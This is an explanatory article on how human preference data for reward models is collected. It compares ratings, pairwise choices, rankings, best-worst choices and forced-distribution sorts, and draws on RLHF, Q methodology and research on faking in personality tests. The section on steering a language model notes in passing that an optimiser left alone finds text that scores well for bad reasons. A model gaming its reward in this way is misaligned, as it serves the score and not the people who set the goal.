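# Forced-distribution ranking for collecting human preference data in reward modelling

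## Reward models and the ways of asking people what they prefer

In forced-distribution ranking, each person sorts a set of items into ordered categories, such as from most to least important. Each category holds a fixed number of items, so only a few can go at the top. Psychologists have had people sort statements this way for decades. Reward modelling, the part of AI development that turns human judgements into a numerical score, mostly relies on a simpler format in which people choose between two answers.

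Developers train a reward model on human judgements to give any AI output a numerical score. They need one when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as they can for a sum. No program can settle which of two poems is better or which reply to a customer is kinder. People can judge such things, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

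### How comparisons become a score

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is the usual early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors ("labelers") wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

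The reward model is a language model in which developers have replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model takes a prompt and a response as input, and the number is the response's score.

No labeler ever supplies such a number, so the developers need a rule that links scores to comparisons. They nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Neural networks also produce negative numbers, so developers write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Some rearranging then gives:

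P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same chance as scores of 101 and 100, and a score of 2.3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted all scores so that the answers written by labelers averaged 0.

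Training looks for scores under which the labelers' actual choices were likely. For each pair, the quantity to reduce (the loss) is:

loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the rejected response is 1 point ahead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap equals, in magnitude, the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last. A comparison that the model already predicts well therefore changes it little.

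A ranking enters this formula as a set of pairs. Four responses make six pairs, and nine make 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap a great deal. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings together and treated them as separate judgements, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem.

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use. The model assumes that one score per response can explain every choice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists ways in which real preferences break that assumption. They drift during labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, and on complex matters they can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

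### How the score steers a language model

The simplest use of a reward model is to let the language model write several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train on that. InstructGPT used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the language model directly towards higher scores. Left alone, such an algorithm will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with:

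adjusted reward = score − β × log(new probability of the text / old probability of the text)

The constant β scales the penalty. If training has made a piece of text ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3β.

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, the reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models had little room to do better on judgements of that quality.

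Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat the reward model as a target for the optimiser and not as an accurate picture of human values. That seems right, and it makes the answer format important, because the target omits whatever people could not express in that format and the optimiser pushes hard towards what is left. Little is publicly known about how preference data is collected. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model came with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface alter people's answers.

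### Five answer sheets for the same four responses

Take an invented prompt from a user whose friend has written a bad novel and wants an opinion. Response A praises the effort and makes two specific criticisms. Response B lists every fault at length. Response C drafts a short message that is frank about the plot and warm about the rest. Response D advises the user to call the novel wonderful. One labeler, who likes C best and D least, might fill in five kinds of answer sheet like this:

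| Format | Task | Completed sheet | Pairs put in order (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score each response alone, 1 to 7 | A 6, B 6, C 6, D 2 | 3 |
| Pairwise choice | Say which of two responses is better | A or C? C | 1 |
| Full ranking | Put all four in order | C, A, B, D | 6 |
| Best-worst choice | Pick the best and the worst | Best C, worst D | 5 |
| Forced distribution | Fill one top place, two middle places, one bottom place | Top C; middle A and B; bottom D | 5 |

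A rating is a judgement of one item alone on a fixed scale. It is the only one of the five methods that records whether the labeler thinks the responses are any good, since a labeler who disliked all four responses could give the same ranking as one who liked them all. But people use scales differently. Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had to normalise absolute scores because two good labelers could agree on the order and still use different numbers, and scores also drifted as the model's outputs changed. Labelers may also ignore most of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask research questions, over 85% of ratings on a five-point scale were a 1 or a 5.

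In a pairwise choice, a person judges which of two items is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version with no middle, which rules out ties. In practice, nearly everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards useful information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" but in only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The sample was small, with 75 comparisons in all.

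A forced choice is any format that requires a person to pick one item over another, with no neutral answer. For example, the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) don't allow individual annotators to mark ties, and a majority vote among at least three people decides close calls.

A full ranking puts every item in order. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four possible completions to each prompt by their own preference. Rankings can include ties, which the InstructGPT interface encouraged for outputs of similar quality. Developers can split a ranking into pairs, as above, or use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. In best-worst scaling, the person picks only the best and worst items in a small set and leaves the rest unordered.

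A forced distribution is a sort into ordered categories, each with a quota, the number of items it must hold, fixed in advance. With four items and quotas of 1, 2 and 1, the sort records exactly the same information as a best-worst choice, so those two rows of the table match. With more items, a sort can record more than a best-worst choice. Eight responses make 28 pairs, of which a best-worst choice orders 13 and a sort with quotas of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 orders 25.

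Quotas make the distribution forced, and many sorting tasks have none. In the interface of *TasteRoute* (2026), a project on video generation, annotators rate each video on several points and then drag the videos into ranked groups of any size, so an annotator who finds them all equally good can put them all in one group. Without quotas, people tend to rate nearly everything highly (end-piling), which removes the trade-offs between items from the data. Quotas restore these trade-offs because an annotator can move one item up only by moving another down.

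### Where forced distributions come from

Forced-distribution ranking comes from psychology. In 1935, the English psychologist William Stephenson proposed correlating people instead of tests. He looked for people who arranged many statements alike, while psychologists normally looked for measurements that rose and fell together across many people. He called the approach Q methodology and set it out in full in his 1953 book *The Study of Behavior*.

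Each participant in a Q study sorts the same set of statements, traditionally on cards, following an instruction such as "sort these from most to least like your own view". The participant places the cards in a grid with a fixed number of places per column. As *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (2019) explains, the grid is usually roughly bell-shaped, with a few places in the tails, for the statements the person feels most strongly about, and more in the middle. The completed grid is that person's Q-sort. Researchers then use factor analysis to find groups of people with similar sorts.

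Grids vary a lot in size. *Patterns of Sociotechnical Design Preferences of Chatbots for Intergenerational Collaborative Innovation* (2022) used one with 19 places in columns of 1, 2, 4, 5, 4, 2 and 1. At the large end, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns:

| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
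|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

A statement's column number shows its priority relative to the other statements. The four negative columns hold 56 statements, and a participant must fill them even if she agrees with all 140. She may therefore believe a statement she places at −2, even though she gives most of the others higher priority.

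### Sorting responses and sorting value statements

InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers to a prompt, while participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues sorted general principles, such as that rules should apply equally to everyone, that people with more resources should help those who struggle, and that it is fine to feel attached to one's own culture. Both tasks produce rankings, but the first is evidence about which answers people prefer and the second about which principles they prefer.

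When labelers sort responses, the set of items changes with every prompt and is small, because someone has to read each answer in full. The result fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly because it gives pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one ranked above the other. But it shows little about why a labeler preferred a response. Someone who put response C on top may value honesty, tact, or short messages. Lambert makes the same complaint about the reward model, which compresses honesty, tone, length, and much else into one number.

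Sorting value statements produces an order of each person's priorities. Researchers can compare these orders across people because everyone sorts the same set and each statement isolates one principle. *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021) did this on a small scale, with users of health apps who placed ten statements on a grid from most to least important. Such a sort cannot train a standard reward model as it stands, because it contains no prompt or response. Somebody has to decide what "honesty before tact" implies for an answer about a bad novel, a further judgement that the participant never made. There is also a known gap between the values people or models state and what they do, so Zheng and colleagues offer their sorts as a diagnosis of priorities. They compared the human sorts with those of 12 language models and did not train a reward model on them.

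Instructions can blur the line between the two tasks. Annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) ranked responses by how well each fitted their own "preferences, values, and interests", so their rankings mix information about values with everything else that made one response nicer to read than another.

In OpenAI's CoVal study, the same participants ranked completions and then rated six criteria that a response might meet. The ratings ran from −10, for something the model should avoid, to 10, for something it should do, and participants could add their own criteria. Each criterion applies to a particular prompt, as a response does, and isolates one property, as a value statement does. The ratings had no quotas, so a participant who cared about all six criteria could give each a 10.

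## Choosing between ratings, pairwise choices, rankings and forced sorts

A team must choose an answer format without knowing how its annotators would have answered in another. Several research groups have compared the answers that people or language models give to the same items in two or more formats. Most of these experiments compare ratings with pairwise choices. The only forced distribution they test is the smallest one, the best-worst choice among four items, and those tests come from text annotation, a neighbouring field in which people label words and short texts.

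### How often ratings and pairwise choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. Thirteen crowd workers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared them in pairs and could answer "equal". The researchers then turned the ratings into an order, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and checked it against the pairwise answers. The two disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both jobs on 42,000 pairs, the figure was 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps the two percentages.)

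These figures count a tie in one format against a winner in the other as a disagreement, and most of the disagreements are of that sort:

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tie, pairwise choice has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings have a winner, pairwise choice is a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
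| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of the human comparisons. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three, which is better than chance but poor for two measurements of the same thing.

Some of this disagreement is unrelated to format, because different people gave the ratings and the pairwise choices. Within the pairwise format, one worker's answer matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, under a rule that gives half a point when only one side says "equal". Applying that rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and pairwise choices, so changing the format lowered agreement about as much as changing the person. This comparison slightly understates the effect of format, because the table compares group verdicts, which should be steadier than a single worker's answer.

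GPT-3.5 is a single annotator, so differences between people can't explain its 58% disagreement rate. But Bansal and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its answer changed. Many of its ties therefore reflect sensitivity to order and are weak evidence that the responses were equally good. GPT-4 had a disagreement rate of 50% in a smaller check.

The researchers also tried a hybrid in which annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, so showing the responses together may change their scores even when the scale stays the same. Disagreements were most common when the two responses were close in quality. There were many such pairs, partly because about 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7 and the human raters often gave full marks. This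 end-piling helps to explain why ratings produced more ties (40.8%) than pairwise choices (30.9%).

The two formats agree much more closely when the same person uses both in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could say that neither response was valid, but they could not choose a tie. The stated preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of that correlation must come from annotators wanting their answers to match, since someone who has just given a 4 and a 2 will rarely prefer the 2. The five-point scale still hid some preferences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness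 ratings.

### Which format trains the better reward model

Wang and colleagues used this matched data to train reward models of both kinds from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, where a reward model should score the better response higher.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
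| Helpfulness ratings, predicted directly | 93.0 |
| Pairwise choices, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Pairwise choices, loss multiplied by strength of preference (1, 2 or 3) | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then pairwise choices with strength | 93.7 |

A further step, which extrapolated the change in the model's weights, raised the last figure to 94.1.

With about 3,000 test prompts, sampling error is roughly half a point, so the gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to be meaningful. Discarding the strength of preference lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than choosing the lower-scoring format did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters if training uses everything the annotators recorded. That is a fair reading of their data, but their annotators all gave ratings before stating a preference, and annotators who are asked only for pairwise choices might choose differently.

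Bansal and colleagues found a larger gap, whose size depended on who was keeping score. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, because they had too few human answers to train on. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, once by pairwise choice and once by rating. The table gives the gain in win rate over an Alpaca response picked at random, in percentage points:

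| Reward model trained on | Gain when judges choose between pairs | Gain when judges rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The researchers interpret the results to mean that an evaluation favours the model whose training data has the same format. Only half of the table supports this. The pairwise model led by 5.9 points under pairwise judging, while the ratings model led by 0.7 points under rating, which is negligible with 553 instructions. The pattern recurred with GPT-3.5 as the judge. It also recurred when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs before training, so the different loss functions are probably not the whole cause. The pairwise model was also trained on more labels, about 46,500 against 24,600.

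A team that collects pairwise choices and then tests its model on more pairwise choices may therefore overestimate how much the format helped. The safest course is to choose the evaluation first and run it in both formats. Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, which consists of pairs and so should have favoured the pairwise models if it favoured either kind. The model trained on ratings still did about as well.

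### When the annotator is a language model

Many teams now collect most of their preference data from language models. Because these models don't get tired or bored, the best format for them may differ from the best format for people.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score responses from 0 to 9, showing it one response at a time in one condition and two together in the others. Differences in score were turned into pairs and used to train an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The model's benchmark average rose from 34.03 before training to 43.45 with responses scored singly and 41.47 with responses scored two at a time. Adding detailed guidelines and requiring explanations did not bring two-at-a-time scoring up to the single-response result, and the most elaborate version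 did worst, at 40.33.

He and colleagues tested whether a language model scores a response better when it can also see a second one. Seeing the second response seems to hurt, perhaps because, as they suggest, two long responses are a lot to process at once. The model gave scores in every condition, so the result doesn't show that ratings work better than pairwise choices. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the data, so applying the result to reward modelling is an inference.

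Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, did include real choices, though on a different task. GPT-3.5 judged how strongly tweets expressed joy, anger, fear or sadness, and the researchers correlated its scores with existing human labels (1 would be a perfect match):

| Format given to GPT-3.5 | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| One tweet rated at a time, best scale | 0.62 |
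| Four tweets rated at a time, best scale | 0.66 |
| Pairwise choices (200 tweets per emotion only) | 0.77 |
| Best-worst choices among four | 0.78 |

Results for single ratings also depended heavily on the range of the scale and the wording of its points, with average correlations from 0.14 to 0.62. Pairwise choices did nearly as well as best-worst choices but needed about six times as many annotations, even though they covered only a fraction of the tweets. When a smaller model was trained on each set of labels and tested on new tweets, best-worst labels again beat the best ratings, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.67 for the ratings and 0.78 for the original human labels.

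Bagdon and colleagues note that this comparison may have favoured best-worst choices, because the human labels they were trying to reproduce came from best-worst choices on the same groups of four. They therefore repeated the test on 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. The advantage of best-worst choices almost disappeared, with both formats scoring 0.68 to two decimals. It reversed when GPT-3.5 judged all six emotions in one prompt, as the human annotators had done, with ratings reaching 0.73 and best-worst choices 0.69. Most headlines had human ratings near the bottom of the scale. GPT-3.5's ratings could also cluster there, but best-worst choices spread the headlines into a bell shape, because every group of four must have a strongest and a weakest member even if all four express little emotion.

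That is the clearest example here of how a format with fixed places can distort the data. It also fits the result from Bansal and colleagues, since in both cases a format looked better when the evaluation used the same format.

### Are forced answers about near-equal items worth having?

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) think this is a mistake, at least for generated video. Two videos from the same prompt are often about equally good, and an annotator who then has to name a winner will guess. The training data records that guess in the same way as a clear preference.

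In theory, the Bradley-Terry model can handle guesses. If ten annotators split five to five on a pair, the best fit correctly gives both responses equal scores. But a pair often has only one label, and a large reward model can learn a guess as if it were a real preference.

To test their claim, Lian and colleagues had five annotators label some of their data both by passing or failing each video alone and by comparing two videos. The annotators agreed more when they judged each video alone. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. The researchers then built their training pairs by pairing videos that passed with videos that failed, even when the two came from different prompts.

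I would not generalise far from this.

The pass-or-fail question is easier because annotators don't have to decide which of two good videos is better, and because they were looking for visible faults such as deformed bodies and broken physics. Nobody can set a pass mark in the same way for how tactfully someone responds to a friend's bad novel.

A second experiment in *SoliReward* makes a stronger case for recording ties. It compared a reward model trained only on pairs with a winner with one also trained on pairs of passing videos marked as equal. The two were about equally accurate (77.6% and 78.3%), but a video generator trained against the second model scored 0.33 on an automatic measure of motion quality, compared with 0.17 when trained against the first. Lian and colleagues explain that pairs with a winner don't limit how far apart two good videos may score. A few can therefore get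 extreme scores for superficial reasons, and the generator then learns to imitate them.

Annotators couldn't report ties in the HelpSteer2 data, so ties showed up as disagreements between them. Between three and five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. This left 22% of pairs with no winner, for example because two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers dropped these pairs, as well as the 10% on which annotators' answers were furthest apart. Removing the disagreements was bound to raise agreement between annotators, and weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

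Banning ties brought out real preferences in 45.5% of the equally rated pairs. In the other 54.5%, it turned individual indecision into disagreement between people, and the forced answers cancelled out. A team can see this disagreement only if it pays several people to judge each pair. With a single annotator per pair, these answers would all have gone into training as preferences.

A forced distribution falls between the two positions. With quotas of 1, 2 and 1, an annotator can put two near-equal responses together in the middle category, but if the two best responses are near-equal, the annotator must still put one of them a category lower. How much noise this adds to reward data is unknown.

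### Judging more than two items at once

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) provides the best controlled evidence for a format with quotas. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected judgements of how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In one version, 20 crowd workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, workers saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each version used about 64,000 annotations.

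To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the annotations into halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two sets of ranks, repeating this 100 times. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap looks small because both formats had so many annotations. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% of the annotations that ratings needed. The gap was larger for difficult items. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Workers who rated the same term a second time changed their rating in 37% of cases.

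Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling and rating scales at equal numbers of annotations, but did not measure time or mental effort. One best-worst annotation covers four terms and requires two decisions. Reaching a reliability of 0.95 takes three sets of four per item with best-worst scaling, or 10 ratings per item, so best-worst scaling saves time only if a set takes less than about 3.3 times as long as one rating. That is plausible for single words. For chatbot responses of several hundred words, most of the time goes into reading, and the saving could disappear because three sets of four require 12 readings per item, compared with 10 for ratings. High reliability also doesn't show that a format measures the right thing, although the two sets of scores here had a correlation of 0.93.

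*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairwise choices with groupwise comparisons while holding feedback time constant. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards. Each spent 21 minutes choosing between pairs of video clips and another 21 minutes using a tool that displayed all the clips in clusters. The tool let them assemble two groups of any size and say which was better.

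The group tool produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise choices in the same time, and 10.8% of them were wrong by the robot's true objective, compared with 12.8% for pairwise choices. It also led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 against 648. With ten participants, Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that this advantage is statistically significant. Participants found the group tool more useful and efficient but the pairwise one easier to use, and one who did very well with both called the group tool "more cognitively demanding".

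The groups had no quotas, so this was not a forced distribution. The tool also let people choose what to compare, which may have mattered more than the grouping. A simulation in the same paper supports this. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, group comparisons selected by an algorithm did worse than pairwise choices, while group comparisons that imitated a person exploring the clips did at least as well. The researchers had also tried extracting every possible pair from each group judgement, but the robot often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, so they extracted only as many pairs as the larger group had members. As with InstructGPT's rankings, pairs from one judgement overlap, so 25 of them contain less information than 25 separate choices.

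### The formats side by side

The table assumes eight responses to one prompt and, for the forced distribution, the same quotas as before (1, 2, 2, 2 and 1).

| Format | Time per item | Ordered pairs gained | Ties | Level | Strength of preference | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (1 to 7) | One reading | 0 to 27 | Yes, as equal scores | Yes | Roughly, from the gap in scores | End-piling; personal use of the scale; drift |
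| Pairwise choice | Seven readings if people judge every pair | 1 per choice | Only with a tie option | No | Only with an added scale | Order on the screen; guesses on near-equal pairs |
| Full ranking | One reading, plus time to compare | 28 without ties | Only if the interface allows them | No | No | Guesses on near-equal neighbours |
| Best-worst choice | One reading per set, plus two picks | 13 | Only among the unpicked items | No | Only from repeated sets | Spreads out items that are alike |
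| Forced distribution | One reading, plus time to sort; no direct test | 25 | Only within a category | No | No direct test | No direct test on model responses |

A team that needs to know whether responses are good enough, for instance to filter out bad training examples, needs ratings. Training on ratings also makes a reward model's scores easier to interpret. The rating model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores on the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, while their best pairwise model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which have no fixed meaning. If the team only needs an order, pairwise choices with a strength scale and a tie option are the best-tested option for human annotators. Sorting is worth considering when there are many short responses per prompt and most ratings fall near the top of the scale.

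For the forced distribution, the pair count and the entries on ties and level follow from the definition. The other three entries are open questions. Nobody appears to have timed people while they sorted model responses into quotas, or checked whether a gap of three categories reflects a stronger preference than a gap of one. There is also no direct comparison of the errors people make when they sort, rate or choose between the same responses. Results on best-worst scaling partly answer these questions for sets of four short texts, and survey researchers have compared ratings with rankings for value statements. A proper test for reward modelling would assign annotators to formats at random, give each group the same responses and the same number of minutes, and judge the resulting reward models by both ratings and pairwise choices.

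## What fixed quotas remove from stated preferences and what they add

An annotator who has to fill quotas of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 can't give all eight responses top marks. This rules out end-piling. It also stops two related habits from raising an annotator's total, because everyone fills the same places. One is leniency, which means scoring everything a point or two higher than colleagues do. The other is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with almost any statement. These effects follow from arithmetic, but whether answers also become more truthful has to be tested by experiment. Nearly all such experiments come from personality testing, where psychologists have studied forced choice since the 1940s.

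A typical test presents statements in small blocks, such as "I am careful over detail" next to "I enjoy working with others", and asks people which describes them best. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, describe how this format can also improve people's judgments of others. Managers who admire one thing about an employee tend to rate everything else highly too, which is known as the halo effect. When managers had to choose between statements instead, their assessments correlated up to 50% more strongly with the employees' related personality traits.

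Annotators may show a similar halo effect when a tidy layout makes a response seem more accurate. But the managers were choosing between qualities of one employee. An annotator who sorts responses by overall quality doesn't have to judge accuracy separately from layout, so quotas on responses leave this effect unchanged.

### Whether forced choice makes people more honest

Job applicants have a reason to describe themselves as diligent and friendly. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in high-stakes and low-stakes settings. Scores were on average 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high, which is negligible. In hiring, the increase was much smaller for most traits than on tests that ask about one statement at a time.

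Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, distrust this figure because a single study of more than 120,000 people dominates it. The supposedly honest group in that study took the test alongside real selection tests, without being told it was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress, their scores would barely differ in any format.

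Martínez and Salgado's analysis found that applicants exaggerated little on four of the five broad personality traits, but more on conscientiousness, which they have good reason to exaggerate. On the most common type of forced-choice test in the data, applicants scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people with less at stake. The difference on single-statement tests was 0.37, so the format made almost no difference for this trait.

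*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) compared the formats more fairly by including only studies with matched tests in both. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and single-statement scores by 0.75. For traits that were especially desirable in the situation, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. Forced choice removed roughly two-fifths of the exaggeration. Both formats predicted outside measures about equally well overall, though forced choice did better when people were faking.

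These gains depend on which statements are grouped together. Cao and Drasgow found that tests were harder to fake when the statements in a block sounded equally desirable, because no option was more flattering than the others. But in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, some blocks remained easy to fake even though the researchers had carefully matched their statements for general desirability. People may notice finer differences in desirability when they see statements side by side. The participants were also pretending to apply for a master's programme in psychology, and the statements may not have been equally desirable for that purpose.

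For reward modelling, this evidence is more relevant when annotators sort value statements than when they sort responses. An annotator has little to gain by pretending to prefer one chatbot answer to another. But someone sorting value statements may want to look principled, and although quotas limit how many values she can rank at the top, she can still fill those places with whichever values sound best.

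### Different opinions, the same sort

Quotas also discard information. Suppose an annotator sorts four responses with quotas of 1, 2 and 1. Any of these ratings from 1 to 7 would fit the same sort, with A at the top, B and C in the middle and D at the bottom:

| A | B | C | D | What the sort hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | All four are good |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | All four are poor |
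| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | B is far better than C |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | The order is arbitrary |

The first two rows differ only in level, meaning how good the responses are overall. Pairwise choices don't record level either, so only a team that switches from ratings loses this information.

Fixed places also create false distinctions. Suppose 30% of a language model's responses are bad, independently of one another. In sets of four, 24% (0.7⁴) contain no bad response, yet the annotator must still put one last. Another 35% contain two or more, so the single bottom place matches the number of bad responses in only 41% of sets. With eight responses and one bottom place, that falls to 20%. Real sets probably match less often, since hard prompts tend to produce several bad responses and easy prompts none.

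The comparison can still be correct, since an annotator may like D least but think it is good. But in the last row of the table, the comparison is false too.

The third row shows a false tie. B deserves a 6 and C a 2, but the middle category has to hold both. Large grids force ties too. In the 140-statement grid that Zheng and colleagues used, only 1,186 of the 9,730 possible pairs (12%) share a column, but all 28 statements in the middle column get a score of 0. It is safer to treat their order as unknown than to conclude that the participant cares equally about them.

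### Why one score can rise only if another falls

Researchers often turn a sort into numbers. In the four-item example, they might give the top item 2 points, the two middle items 1 each and the bottom item 0, so everyone's points add up to 4. Scores with the same total for every person are called ipsative, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself", because each item's score is relative only to the same person's other items.

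Now suppose many people sort the same m value statements, and an analyst correlates the scores for each pair of statements across people. The total never varies, so its variance is zero. The variance of a total is also the sum of the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between different parts. If every statement's score has the same variance, σ², there are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions:

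0 = mσ² + m(m − 1) × average covariance

The average covariance must therefore be −σ²/(m − 1). Dividing by σ² gives the average correlation:

average correlation = −1/(m − 1)

The average correlation between scores is −0.33 for four statements, −0.11 for ten and −0.03 for 30. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares emphasise that this happens whatever the true relationships are. If people who valued honesty also tended to value tact, fairness and privacy, and ratings of all four correlated at +0.5, the correlations between the forced scores would still average −0.33. An analyst unaware of the constraint might report that the four values conflict.

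When the variances differ, the average covariance is still negative, but the formula for the average correlation no longer holds exactly.

The fixed total also distorts later analysis. Suppose researchers want to know whether older annotators care more about the four values. Because the total is constant, its covariance with age is zero, so the four separate covariances with age must add up to zero. Even if older annotators cared more about all four, the data would show at least one value mattering less to them, or no relationship between age and any value. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give an example from an older critique of ipsative tests, in which a group of scientists gets a low average score for aesthetic interest, even though they may like art as much as anyone else, because their score for theoretical interest is very high.

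Standard statistical tools also fail. Any one score can be calculated from the rest, so a regression can't include them all as separate predictors, and maximum-likelihood factor analysis, a common way to look for groups of related items, can't run. Principal components analysis, a simpler technique, runs but tends to produce artificial opposites. Reliability estimates go wrong because they count changes of rank as inconsistency. A person may rank one statement about honesty first in its block and another last in a different block only because the second block had stronger competitors. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, researchers disagree about whether the usual formulas overstate or understate the reliability of ipsative tests.

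The distortion from fixed quotas shrinks as the number of items grows. With 140 statements, the average correlation between statements is only −0.007. Q methodology mostly avoids the problem because it correlates people, not statements. A correlation between two people's sorts ignores their average scores, so fixing those averages doesn't affect it. The distortion becomes a problem when researchers take a small set of sorted items and either correlate the items or compare groups of people on one item at a time.

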